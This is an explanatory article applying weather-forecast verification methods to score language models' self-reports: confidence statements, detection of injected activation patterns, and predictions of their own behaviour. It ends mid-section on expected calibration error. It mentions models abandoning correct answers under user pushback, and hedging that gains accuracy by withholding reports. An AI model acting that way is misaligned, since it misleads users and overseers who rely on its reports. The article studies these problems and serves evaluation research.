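# Testing whether language models' self-reports are informative and whether they are correct

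## What it means for a self-report to be informative and to be correct

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who work with these models often ask them how sure they are of an answer, whether something unusual is going on inside them, or how they would act in a given situation. The reply is a self-report, a statement by a model about its own knowledge, internal state or behaviour. Developers and safety researchers would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model takes far less work than testing it in every situation it might face.

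A self-report is correct when what it literally says matches the facts. It is informative when it varies with the facts, so that a person who knows the report has reason to revise their beliefs. These properties are easy to confuse, but a report can have either one without the other. Most of the tools for distinguishing them come from meteorology, where forecasters have been comparing predictions with the weather since the nineteenth century.

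### Three kinds of self-report

Some self-reports state a degree of confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of success on each before any attempt. The models then attempted the tasks. The ground truth, the independently established fact against which a researcher scores the report, was whether the model's program worked.

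Other self-reports concern internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a known concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The ground truth is whether Lindsey had added a pattern.

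Models also predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict, for each exam subject, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the predictions with the measured rates. Long (2026) groups much of the research similarly in the reading list *Internal experience machines*.

The quality of the ground truth differs between these cases. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that when researchers alter the activations, they set the fact themselves, so they know what changed, where and by how much. A behavioural rate is only an estimate from a limited number of trials, so even a perfect prediction of the true rate would differ slightly from the measured one.

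Researchers often compare a self-report with other evidence about the same model. Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model computes, before each token, for every token that could come next. A sampled answer is a text produced by drawing tokens according to those probabilities, so asking the same question ten times may produce several different answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. For example, in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of a question, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which can change both its behaviour and its statements about that behaviour.

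### The two-by-two table

Suppose a researcher alters a model's activations in 100 of 200 trials and asks the model after each trial whether anything changed. The numbers below are invented.

| Model's answer | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 (hits) | 60 (false alarms) | 70 |
| "No" | 90 (misses) | 40 (correct negatives) | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Meteorologists use the same cell labels for forecasts of rain or fog, as the reference site *Forecast verification* explains. The hit rate, H, is the share of cases with the condition that get a "yes" report, here 10 out of 100. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of cases without the condition that get a "yes" report, here 60 out of 100. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases in which the condition holds, here one half. These three numbers determine all the proportions in the table. *Verification of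 Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) makes this point about yes/no forecasts in general. The false alarm *ratio*, which is easily confused with the false alarm rate, is the share of "yes" reports that are wrong, here 60 out of 70.

The model is right in 10 + 40 = 50 trials, or 25% of the time, which is much worse than tossing a coin. But a researcher who has seen the table can reverse every answer and be right in the other 150, or 75%. A "no" from this model is fairly good evidence that something did change.

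A yes/no report is informative when H and F differ, which means that the report and the truth are statistically dependent. If they were independent, the 70 "yes" answers would tend to split evenly between the two columns, 35 and 35, instead of 10 and 60. The share of correct reports is a separate quantity, bH + (1 − b)(1 − F), which here is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Swapping "yes" and "no" in every report would raise the share correct from 25% to 75% but leave the dependence unchanged, because only correctness depends on what the words mean.

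H and F are estimates from samples, so they will differ a little by chance even when the report carries no information. A gap of 50 percentage points with 100 trials on each side is nearly nine times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, though chance could explain a gap of five points. Reversing the model's answers also requires a record of trials where the truth is known. A user who meets this model for the first time has no reason to reverse its answers and will be misled by them.

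### When the condition is rare

If a researcher alters only 10 trials in 1,000, a model that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. But its hit rate and false alarm rate are both zero, and its answers give no information about whether a trial was altered. Reversing its answers would make it wrong 99% of the time and equally uninformative. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how meteorologists ran into this problem with tornado forecasts in 1884 and devised skill scores to deal with it.

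A model that always answers "yes" also gives uninformative reports. Ferrara notes that such a model detects every alteration, so its raw detection rate looks perfect. Only sham trials, in which the researcher asks about a change without having made one, can show that H and F are both 1. An experiment without sham trials cannot establish that a yes/no report is informative, however often the model answers correctly.

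If the model from the table keeps its hit rate and false alarm rate in the setting where changes are rare, 1,000 trials will produce 1 hit, 9 misses, 594 false alarms and 396 correct negatives. The model is then right 39.7% of the time. Reversing its answers raises this to 60.3%, still far below the 99% achieved by always answering "no". The best single guess is therefore "unaltered", whatever the model answers.

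The reports are still informative. After a "no", the chance that the researcher altered the trial is 9 in 405, or 2.2%. After a "yes", it is 1 in 595, or about 0.17%. The trial was probably unaltered in either case, but the thirteenfold difference would help someone who has time to inspect only some of the trials choose which ones.

### Two ways to read the same table

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed starting from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, that is, how often each forecast goes with each outcome. For self-reports this is the two-by-two table or a larger version of it. They then divided the joint distribution into simpler parts in two ways:

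- p(report, truth) = p(report | truth) × p(truth)
- p(report, truth) = p(truth | report) × p(report)

The vertical bar means "given". The upper line is the likelihood-base rate factorization, which separates how reports are distributed given the truth from how common the condition is. For a yes/no report, it consists of H, F and b. The lower line is the calibration-refinement factorization, which separates how the truth is distributed given each report from how often the model gives that report.

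Each reading suits a different question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can tell altered from unaltered trials needs the distribution of reports given the truth. A user deciding whether to believe a "no" needs the distribution of the truth given the report. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989) describes the same choice for weather services. Grouping cases by forecast helps answer questions such as "What does a temperature forecast of -10 °C really mean?", while grouping them by observation helps show whether a method can separate good flying weather from bad.

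The base rate b connects the two readings. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the condition holds after a "yes" is bH / (bH + (1 − b)F). This equals b, the chance before the report, exactly when H = F (leaving aside a condition that always or never holds, and a "yes" that never occurs). So both readings agree on whether a report is informative. But the chance that the condition holds after a given report changes with the base rate, even when H and F stay the same. A "no" meant a 69% chance of alteration in the balanced experiment and a 2.2% chance in the rare setting. Laboratory studies often balance their trials half and half for convenience, and the 69% would be badly wrong in use if real alterations were uncommon. H and F may also shift between settings, for instance if the prompt mentions how often changes occur.

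The way cases are grouped can make errors easier or harder to see. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. On 42 days the temperature changed by roughly 20 °F or more from the day before, but one automated system forecast such a change only 21 times, so it must have forecast a smaller change for at least half of those days. Brooks and Doswell found this failing much less visible when they grouped the cases by forecast than when they grouped them by what happened. Similarly, a language model that seldom reports an unusual state could look reasonably accurate if researchers examined only the occasions on which it reported one.

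### Reports on a scale

Many self-reports are numbers, such as a probability of success. A stated probability of 70% is correct if the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives that figure. A set of such reports is informative if success rates differ between the tasks that receive different figures. Suppose a model gives 90% to tasks it solves 50% of the time and 80% to tasks it solves 10% of the time. Both figures are far too high, but the reports are informative because they separate the tasks by success rate. Meteorologists call this property "resolution", and *Forecast verification* stresses that a system can have it even when its forecasts are wrong. If a model gave 30% to every task and solved 30% of them, its reports would be correct but uninformative. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, depends on both properties.

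Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, but most still tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. When asked about abandoning correct answers, a Llama model in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions gave no information about which subjects were riskier.

### Whether the state causes the report

A self-report can be informative without giving any sign of privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. For example, a model may have learned from its training text that questions about obscure people are hard, and so state low confidence when asked one. Its confidence would then be informative about its success, but anyone who read the question could have made the same estimate. Blandfort and Pawar found something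 similar for behaviour, where other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's conduct at least as well as its own answers did.

Researchers define introspection differently, but several make causation part of the definition. Comsa and Shanahan's (2025) definition, which *Don't Ask* (2026) cites, requires a causal connection between the state and the report. Lindsey sets out four criteria. The first is accuracy, which means that the model describes its internal state correctly. The second is grounding, which means that the description causally depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. Lindsey's example of accuracy without grounding is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The statement is true, but the model may make it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

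The invented experiment comes close to the reverse case. If the researcher chose at random which trials to alter, then, chance aside, the alteration must have caused the difference between 10 and 60 "yes" answers. The state therefore influences the report, but the report is still wrong three times out of four. Experiments that change activations are valuable because they can establish the direction of influence, which a correlation between confidence and success cannot.

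Lindsey's remaining criteria restrict how the influence may occur. Internality rules out cases where a model works out its state by reading its own earlier output, as when a model steered towards a topic notices after a few sentences that it keeps returning to it. Metacognitive representation requires the model to register the state as a state before or while reporting it. If a researcher stimulates activations that favour the word "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, the model may answer "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. Ferrara calls this direct route from altered activations to altered words first-order leakage, as opposed to second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads the state of another.

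Lindsey partly addresses this problem by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" does not by itself make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this gives indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same four criteria and adds interventions on the internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it locates the change.

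## Scoring yes/no statements: Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. The dispute over how to score these forecasts produced many of the measures that researchers now apply to yes/no reports. Murphy pools the results for March, April and May as follows.

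| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged the forecasts by the percentage that were correct. Over the three months, 2,708 out of 2,803 were correct, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

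Finley had reports from about 800 stations, too few to catch every tornado, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been hits. The forecasts also described conditions in a district only as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, and Finley translated these words into "tornado" and "no tornado" for scoring. But conditions can be favorable without a tornado occurring. Researchers make a similar translation when they turn a language model's free text into "yes" or "no", and every score depends on it.

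### What each score measures

Statisticians usually write a for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses, d for correct negatives and n for the total. (The letter b stood for the base rate in the previous section. From here on it means the number of false alarms.)

| Score | Formula | Finley | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (a + d) / n | 0.966 | Share of all forecasts that were right |
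| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 1.96 | Tornado forecasts per tornado observed |
| Share of tornado forecasts that came true | a / (a + b) | 0.28 | Chance of a tornado after a "tornado" forecast |
| Peirce skill score | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | 0.52 | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
| Heidke skill score | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)] | 0.36 | Share of the possible improvement on chance that the forecaster achieved |
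| Gilbert skill score | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r), where r = (a + b)(a + c) / n | 0.22 | Hits beyond chance, relative to all occasions with a tornado forecast or observed |
| Odds ratio | ad / bc | 45.3 | Odds of a tornado after "tornado", divided by the odds after "no tornado" |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.96 | The odds ratio, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |

Gilbert's score corrects for the hits that a forecaster would get by luck. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect r = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Finley had 28. Gilbert subtracted r both from the 28 and from the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or observers saw one, which gives a score of 26.2 / 121.2. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, points out that r is the expected cell count under independence, which is central to analysing such tables and which historians usually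 trace to later work by Francis Galton and Karl Pearson.

In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce scored the forecasts differently, by imagining that an infallible forecaster handles a share i of the occasions and someone guessing at random handles the rest. If the guesser forecasts a tornado with probability g, the hit rate is i + (1 − i)g and the false alarm rate is (1 − i)g. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate leaves i. For Finley's forecasts, i is 0.52, so his results match a mixture of 52% perfect foresight and 48% guessing. The same quantity is called Youden's J in medicine, and it equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, where balanced accuracy is a measure used in machine learning.

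The Heidke score corrects the proportion correct for chance. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would be right 94.7% of the time, and Finley gained 1.9 of the remaining 5.3 percentage points. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived this score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke. Doolittle considered percentages that mix forecasts of tornadoes with forecasts of quiet weather worthless, and wrote that removing chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Psychologists and machine learning researchers know the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

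The odds ratio is easy to misread. It means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a tornado forecast (28 to 72) as after a "no tornado" forecast (23 to 2,680). Tornado forecasts were still usually wrong, but *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit.

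Names and values also vary between publications. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calls the ratio without the correction for chance, a / (a + b + c), the "Gilbert skill score". It is 0.23 here. Stephenson also reports a Heidke score of 0.365 for Finley, although the paper's formula gives 0.355.

### Why several scores are zero together

A yes/no report carries no information when the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, that is, when a / (a + c) = b / (b + d). Multiplying out gives ab + ad = ab + bc, so ad = bc.

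Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, show that the hits, a, exceed the number expected by chance, r, by (ad − bc) / n, and that the correct negatives exceed their chance level by the same amount. Each chance-corrected score is this surplus divided by a positive quantity. The Peirce score can be written as (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(b + d)], and the numerator of the Heidke score is 2(ad − bc). The logarithm of the odds ratio is log(ad) − log(bc). As long as the denominators are not zero, these three measures, Gilbert's score and Yule's Q are all zero exactly when ad = bc. For Finley's forecasts, ad is 75,040 and bc is 1,656.

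The proportion correct has no fixed value for uninformed forecasts. A forecaster with no information can score 98.2% by always forecasting "no tornado", 94.7% by forecasting "tornado" at random as often as Finley did, or 1.8% by always forecasting "tornado". Readers can't judge from a high score whether forecasts are informative unless they also know what an uninformed forecaster would have scored.

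### Reversing, rebalancing and hedging

The scores are zero for the same forecasts but otherwise behave very differently. The table below shows four changes to Finley's forecasts. In "Reversed", every "tornado" becomes "no tornado" and vice versa. In "Half tornadoes", Finley's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, but tornadoes occur on half of all occasions. In "Hedged", an example from Stephenson, Finley withdraws 49% of the tornado forecasts at random, leaving 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives.

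| Score | Original | Reversed | Half tornadoes | Hedged | Never "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 96.6% | 3.4% | 76.1% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Frequency bias | 1.96 | 53.0 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Share of tornado forecasts that came true | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.27 | undefined |
| Peirce | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Gilbert | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
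| Odds ratio | 45.3 | 0.02 | 45.3 | 27.8 | undefined |
| Yule's Q | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | undefined |

Reversing the answers preserves their information, so the Peirce score and Yule's Q change sign but not size, and the odds ratio becomes 1/45.3. But the Heidke score falls from 0.36 to −0.02. A researcher who saw only the −0.02 might conclude that the reports were close to random, even though they separate tornadoes from quiet weather exactly as well as before.

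A researcher can also swap "yes" and "no" in the question, so that "yes" means "no tornado". Hits and correct negatives then switch places, as do false alarms and misses. The proportion correct, the odds ratio, Yule's Q and the Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores all stay the same. But the share of "yes" forecasts that came true rises from 0.28 to 0.99, because nearly every "no tornado" forecast was right.

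Changing the base rate does not affect the Peirce score or the odds ratio because they depend only on the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The Heidke score rises to 0.52, equal to the Peirce score, and the share of tornado forecasts that came true rises from 0.28 to 0.95. Two laboratories that test the same model with different proportions of altered trials could therefore report quite different Heidke scores. Their Peirce scores should agree, provided the model's hit and false alarm rates stay constant.

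The drawback of this stability is that extra false alarms barely lower the Peirce score when the condition is rare. If Finley had issued twice as many false alarms, 144 instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, because 144 is still a small part of the 2,752 cases without a tornado. The Heidke score would have dropped to 0.23. The share of tornado forecasts that came true would have dropped to 0.16, which matters to anyone who has to act on each warning.

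Hedging means giving a forecast that differs from what one believes in order to get a better score. The coin-tossing in Stephenson's example discards information and halves the Peirce score, yet it raises the proportion correct. A developer who selected models for accuracy on rare internal changes could likewise prefer a model that randomly withholds reports of them. Yule's Q would hardly reveal the loss either, since it falls only from 0.96 to 0.93. Stephenson counts this stability as an advantage, because a score should not change much with small changes in how often a forecaster says "yes". But the hedged forecasts miss half of the tornadoes that Finley had correctly forecast, so a reader needs another score alongside Yule's Q.

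### Equitability

In 1992 Gandin and Murphy introduced the term "equitable" for scores that give no advantage to any particular way of guessing. They set two requirements:

- Every random forecaster gets the same expected score, and so does anyone who always gives the same forecast.
- The score is a weighted sum of the four cells, plus a constant, and the weights depend on nothing in the table except the base rate.

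Only the Peirce score and linear functions of it satisfy both requirements. The Heidke score gives all guessers an expected value of zero, but its weights also depend on how often the forecaster says "yes". *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) argues that the requirement about weights can be dropped, because the benefit comes from giving all guessers the same expected score. A score that doesn't do this can rank a lucky style of guessing above a forecaster with some skill.

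They also show that Gilbert's score, which many meteorologists call the "equitable threat score", fails the test because random forecasts get a slightly positive value on average. The error is under 0.01 with more than about 30 cases.

Yule's Q has a much larger problem. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, random forecasts that say "yes" 2% of the time get an average Q of about −0.5 instead of the expected zero. These forecasts average 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 hits, so about two times in three they have none. With no hits, ad is zero and Q is −1, and the occasional hit does not raise Q enough to compensate. Hogan and colleagues find that it takes more than 25,000 cases to bring the average within 0.01 of zero. An experimenter who tested a model on a few rare alterations could easily get a strongly negative Q even if the model was only guessing.

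Equitability is also hard to apply to stated probabilities. A score is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that no proper score, including the Brier score, is equitable. If Finley had given a 2% chance of a tornado every time, his Brier score would have been about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%, though neither forecast distinguishes between days.

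### Why one number is not enough

A table with a given total can still vary in three independent ways, so many different tables get the same value on any single score. Stephenson recommends the Peirce score, Yule's Q and the frequency bias as a complete set, but two different tables can share all three values. A forecaster with a hit rate of 97%, a false alarm rate of 45% and a base rate of 31% has the same three values as Finley, but would be right only 68% of the time. Reporting the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate instead avoids the ambiguity.

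Ebert and Milne nevertheless argue that the Peirce score is the right skill score for forecasts of rare and severe events. They want a measure that corrects for chance, treats the observed events as the standard for forecasts, and counts a missed disaster as worse than a false alarm. Their example compares two forecasts, each with 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. Forecast A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and forecast B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both are 98.8% correct and have a Heidke score of 0.62, but A has a Peirce score of 0.82 and B has 0.50.

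The example is an imperfect comparison because A covers 6 events and B covers 10, so the two forecasts cannot be for the same days. Also, when a model reports on its own state, a missed alteration may not always be worse than a false alarm, since that depends on what the user does with the report. The argument about the standard applies better to self-reports, at least when the question is whether a model's answers follow its internal state. A user who has only the answer would instead want a score like the one H. H. Clayton later proposed, which is the chance of a tornado after a forecast of "tornado" minus the chance after a forecast of "no tornado". For Finley, this is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.27.

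Pooling forecasts can also hide differences between groups. Finley's April forecasts had a Peirce score of 0.77, while his 16-hour forecasts for May had a score of 0.26. These figures are based on 14 and 10 tornadoes, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the pooled score of 0.52 describes neither group well. Pooling can even make guesswork look skilful, as Hamill and Juras (2006) warn. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 10 right. It claims success on a random 90 of the easy questions and a random 10 of the hard ones. Within each group the claims are uninformative, so the expected Peirce score is zero. In the combined table, however, the hit rate is 82% and the false alarm rate is 18%, which gives a Peirce score of 0.64. The claims reflect only which group of questions is harder, which the researcher may already have known.

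### Graded reports: ROC, AUROC and d-prime

When a model gives a number, such as a confidence of 80%, a researcher can choose a threshold and treat every report at or above it as a "yes". Each threshold gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where no report counts as "yes" to the corner where every report does. If the reports are uninformative, the curve is the diagonal between those corners.

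The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a simple interpretation. If s₁ is the report for a randomly chosen positive case and s₀ the report for a randomly chosen negative one, then

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

Suppose a model states 95%, 90% and 80% confidence for three tasks that it then solves, and 90%, 85%, 75% and 70% for four that it fails. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a solved and a failed task. The solved task has the higher figure in 9 pairs and one pair is tied, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 9.5 / 12 = 0.79. The model's average confidence is 84%, but it solved only 43% of the tasks. Halving all seven figures would bring the average down to 42%, close to the actual success rate, but the AUROC would still be 0.79 because the order would not change. *Forecast verification* treats the AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, since a biased forecast with a good ROC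 curve may become useful after calibration.

A yes/no report gives only one point between the two corners. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + H − F) / 2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. For Finley, the area is 0.76. It adds no information beyond the Peirce score, H − F.

Psychologists often use another measure, d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

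Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has this proportion below it. We assume that each case produces some inner quantity of evidence, that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width with or without the condition, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a certain level. Then d′ is the distance between the means of the two bell curves in standard deviations. For Finley it is 0.12 − (−1.94) = 2.06. A more cautious observer with the same evidence would have lower hit and false alarm rates but the same d′. Under these assumptions the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Finley's would be 0.93.

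The gap between 0.76 and 0.93 comes entirely from assumptions about thresholds Finley never used. A single pair of rates cannot show whether the assumption of equal bell curves is right. Stephenson notes that curves with a constant odds ratio look much like the ROC curves of real weather forecasts, and the one through Finley's point also has an area of about 0.93. This gives some support for the higher figure in meteorology, but that support may not carry over to language models.

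The curve also explains why hedging by coin toss does harm that ordinary caution need not do. Finley's random withdrawals lowered the false alarm rate to 1.3% and the hit rate to 27%. If Finley had instead dropped the least promising forecasts and moved along the curve with an odds ratio of 45.3, the hit rate would have been 38% at the same false alarm rate.

AUROC and d-prime are designed to exclude bias, so neither can establish that a report is correct. AUROC can also miss information. If a model succeeds when its confidence is moderate and fails when its confidence is very high or very low, the AUROC may be 0.5 even though the reports separate success from failure perfectly. Mutual information would detect this relationship because it does not depend on how the reports are ranked.

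### How certain the odds ratio is

For reasonably large cells, the log odds ratio follows an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

For Finley's table, the log odds ratio is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31. This is more than 12 standard errors above zero, so the forecasts clearly carried information. The odds ratio is still rather uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 82. The Peirce score of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.07.

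The standard error depends mostly on the smallest cells. The 23 misses account for nearly half of the sum under the square root and the 2,680 correct negatives for less than 1%, so thousands more correct negatives would barely have reduced the standard error. Stephenson advises against relying on the formula when any cell count is below about 5. If a cell is empty, the standard error is infinite and the odds ratio is zero or infinite.

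Empty cells are likely in tests of self-reports, because a cautious model may raise no false alarms. If a model reports a change in 8 of 20 altered trials and in none of 20 sham trials, the odds ratio is infinite and Yule's Q is 1, its maximum, even though the model missed 12 alterations. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell, which makes the odds ratio about 28, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 530. An exact calculation shows that all 8 "yes" answers would fall among the altered trials only 0.16% of the time if the answers had nothing to do with the alterations. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the reports are informative but hardly any about how large the odds ratio is.

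### Association and agreement

We can test whether reports are informative with measures of association and whether they are correct with measures of agreement. The Heidke and Gilbert scores combine the two. They are zero for guessing, but they also fall when informative answers are reversed or include too many or too few yeses. Frequency bias is only a weak measure of agreement because it compares the total number of tornadoes forecast with the total observed, and a forecaster could match the totals while being wrong about every tornado.

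| Kind | Scores | Value when report and truth are independent | Effect of reversing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Peirce, log odds ratio, Yule's Q, d-prime, AUROC | 0 (AUROC: 0.5) | Same distance from that value, on the other side |
| Agreement | Proportion correct, share of "yes" reports that come true, frequency bias (totals only) | Depends on the base rate or on how often the report is "yes" | Can change from very good to very bad |
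| Both | Heidke, Gilbert | 0 | Changes sign and usually size |

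## Stated confidence: splitting the Brier score for five Qwen models

A single failure cannot show that a stated probability was wrong, so researchers score many reports together, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of success in case i, yᵢ is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25 regardless of how often it succeeds.

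### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score worsens when reports are incorrect and improves when they are informative, so the total cannot show which is responsible for a result. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) separates the two effects, and the derivation needs only school algebra.

Reports that state the same probability form one group. Group k contains nₖ reports that state the probability pₖ, and the model succeeds in a fraction oₖ of these cases. Its success rate over all N cases is o.

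Within group k, a share oₖ of the reports has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)², and the rest have a squared error of pₖ². The average is

oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The term (pₖ − oₖ)² is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The term oₖ(1 − oₖ) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the stated probability were exactly oₖ.

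Now average over the groups, weighting each by its size. The variance of all outcomes, o(1 − o), is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the success rates between them, so

Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ) = o(1 − o) − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)².

Putting the pieces together gives

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o),

or calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Calibration error is zero when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. Murphy called this term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value means poor calibration. Resolution is zero when all groups have the same success rate, which means that the reports carry no information about success. The resolution term uses the stated probabilities pₖ only to group cases, so a model could say "purple" instead of 95% and have the same resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall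 success rate and equals the Brier score of someone who states that rate every time.

### Two invented models

Suppose model A outputs a confidence of 95% on 100 questions and gets 60 of them right, then outputs 80% on 100 others and gets 20 right. Model B gets 80 of the same 200 questions right and outputs a confidence of 40% on every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Model A, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
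| Stated confidence | 95% or 80% | 40% | 60% or 20% |
| Calibration error | 0.241 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.441 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

Model A's calibration error is the average of (0.95 − 0.60)² and (0.80 − 0.20)². Its resolution is (0.60 − 0.40)², because both groups' success rates are 20 points from the overall rate. Taken at face value, A's reports score far worse than B's, and worse than saying 50% every time. But a user who knows A's record can read "95%" as 60% and "80%" as 20%, which lowers the score to 0.200. This can't help with B, because its reports are all the same. As with reversing yes/no answers, the user needs a record of earlier cases, and the success rates must stay the same in new ones.

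Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's result to every strictly proper score, meaning every score for which a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating their true belief. The expected score splits into uncertainty, resolution and calibration terms, though each score measures distances between probabilities differently. Bröcker also proved that the recalibrated report gets the best average score of all forecasts that can be computed from the original report. For model A, the best Brier score is 0.200. Without recalibration, there is no general rule for how a score will rank two forecasters, even if one has strictly more information, as with models A and B.

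The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its resolution term is the mutual information between report and outcome, in bits. For model A, this is 0.125 bits out of an uncertainty of 0.971 bits, or 13%. With the Brier score, A's resolution is 0.040 out of an uncertainty of 0.240, or 17%. The percentages differ because the two scores weight the same information differently, but B's resolution is zero under both.

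### What bins leave over

The decomposition is exact when all the reports in each group are identical. If a model uses many different values, most groups contain only a few cases, so researchers usually combine neighbouring values into bins and treat each bin's average as the stated probability. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that recovering the Brier score then requires adding the within-bin variance of the reports and subtracting twice their within-bin covariance with the outcomes.

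Putting all of model A's reports into one bin from 80% to 100% shows how much this can matter. The bin has an average report of 87.5% and a success rate of 40%. Murphy's three terms become 0.226 − 0 + 0.240 = 0.466. The resolution is 0 only because the bin contains both kinds of report. The Brier score is still 0.441, and the variance term, which adds 0.006, and the covariance term, which subtracts 0.030, account for the difference.

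Narrow bins, by contrast, inflate both calibration error and resolution, because the observed success rate in a small group differs from the true rate by chance. With K groups, uninformative reports have an expected resolution of o(1 − o)(K − 1)/N. For 100 questions, ten groups and a success rate of one half, that is 0.0225, more than half of model A's resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of Murphy's formula without bins. It uses isotonic regression, which fits success rates that never fall as stated confidence rises. Like AUROC, this version would therefore miss information in the reports of a model that succeeds most often when its confidence is moderate.

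### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers often report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. It is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |p̄ₖ − oₖ|,

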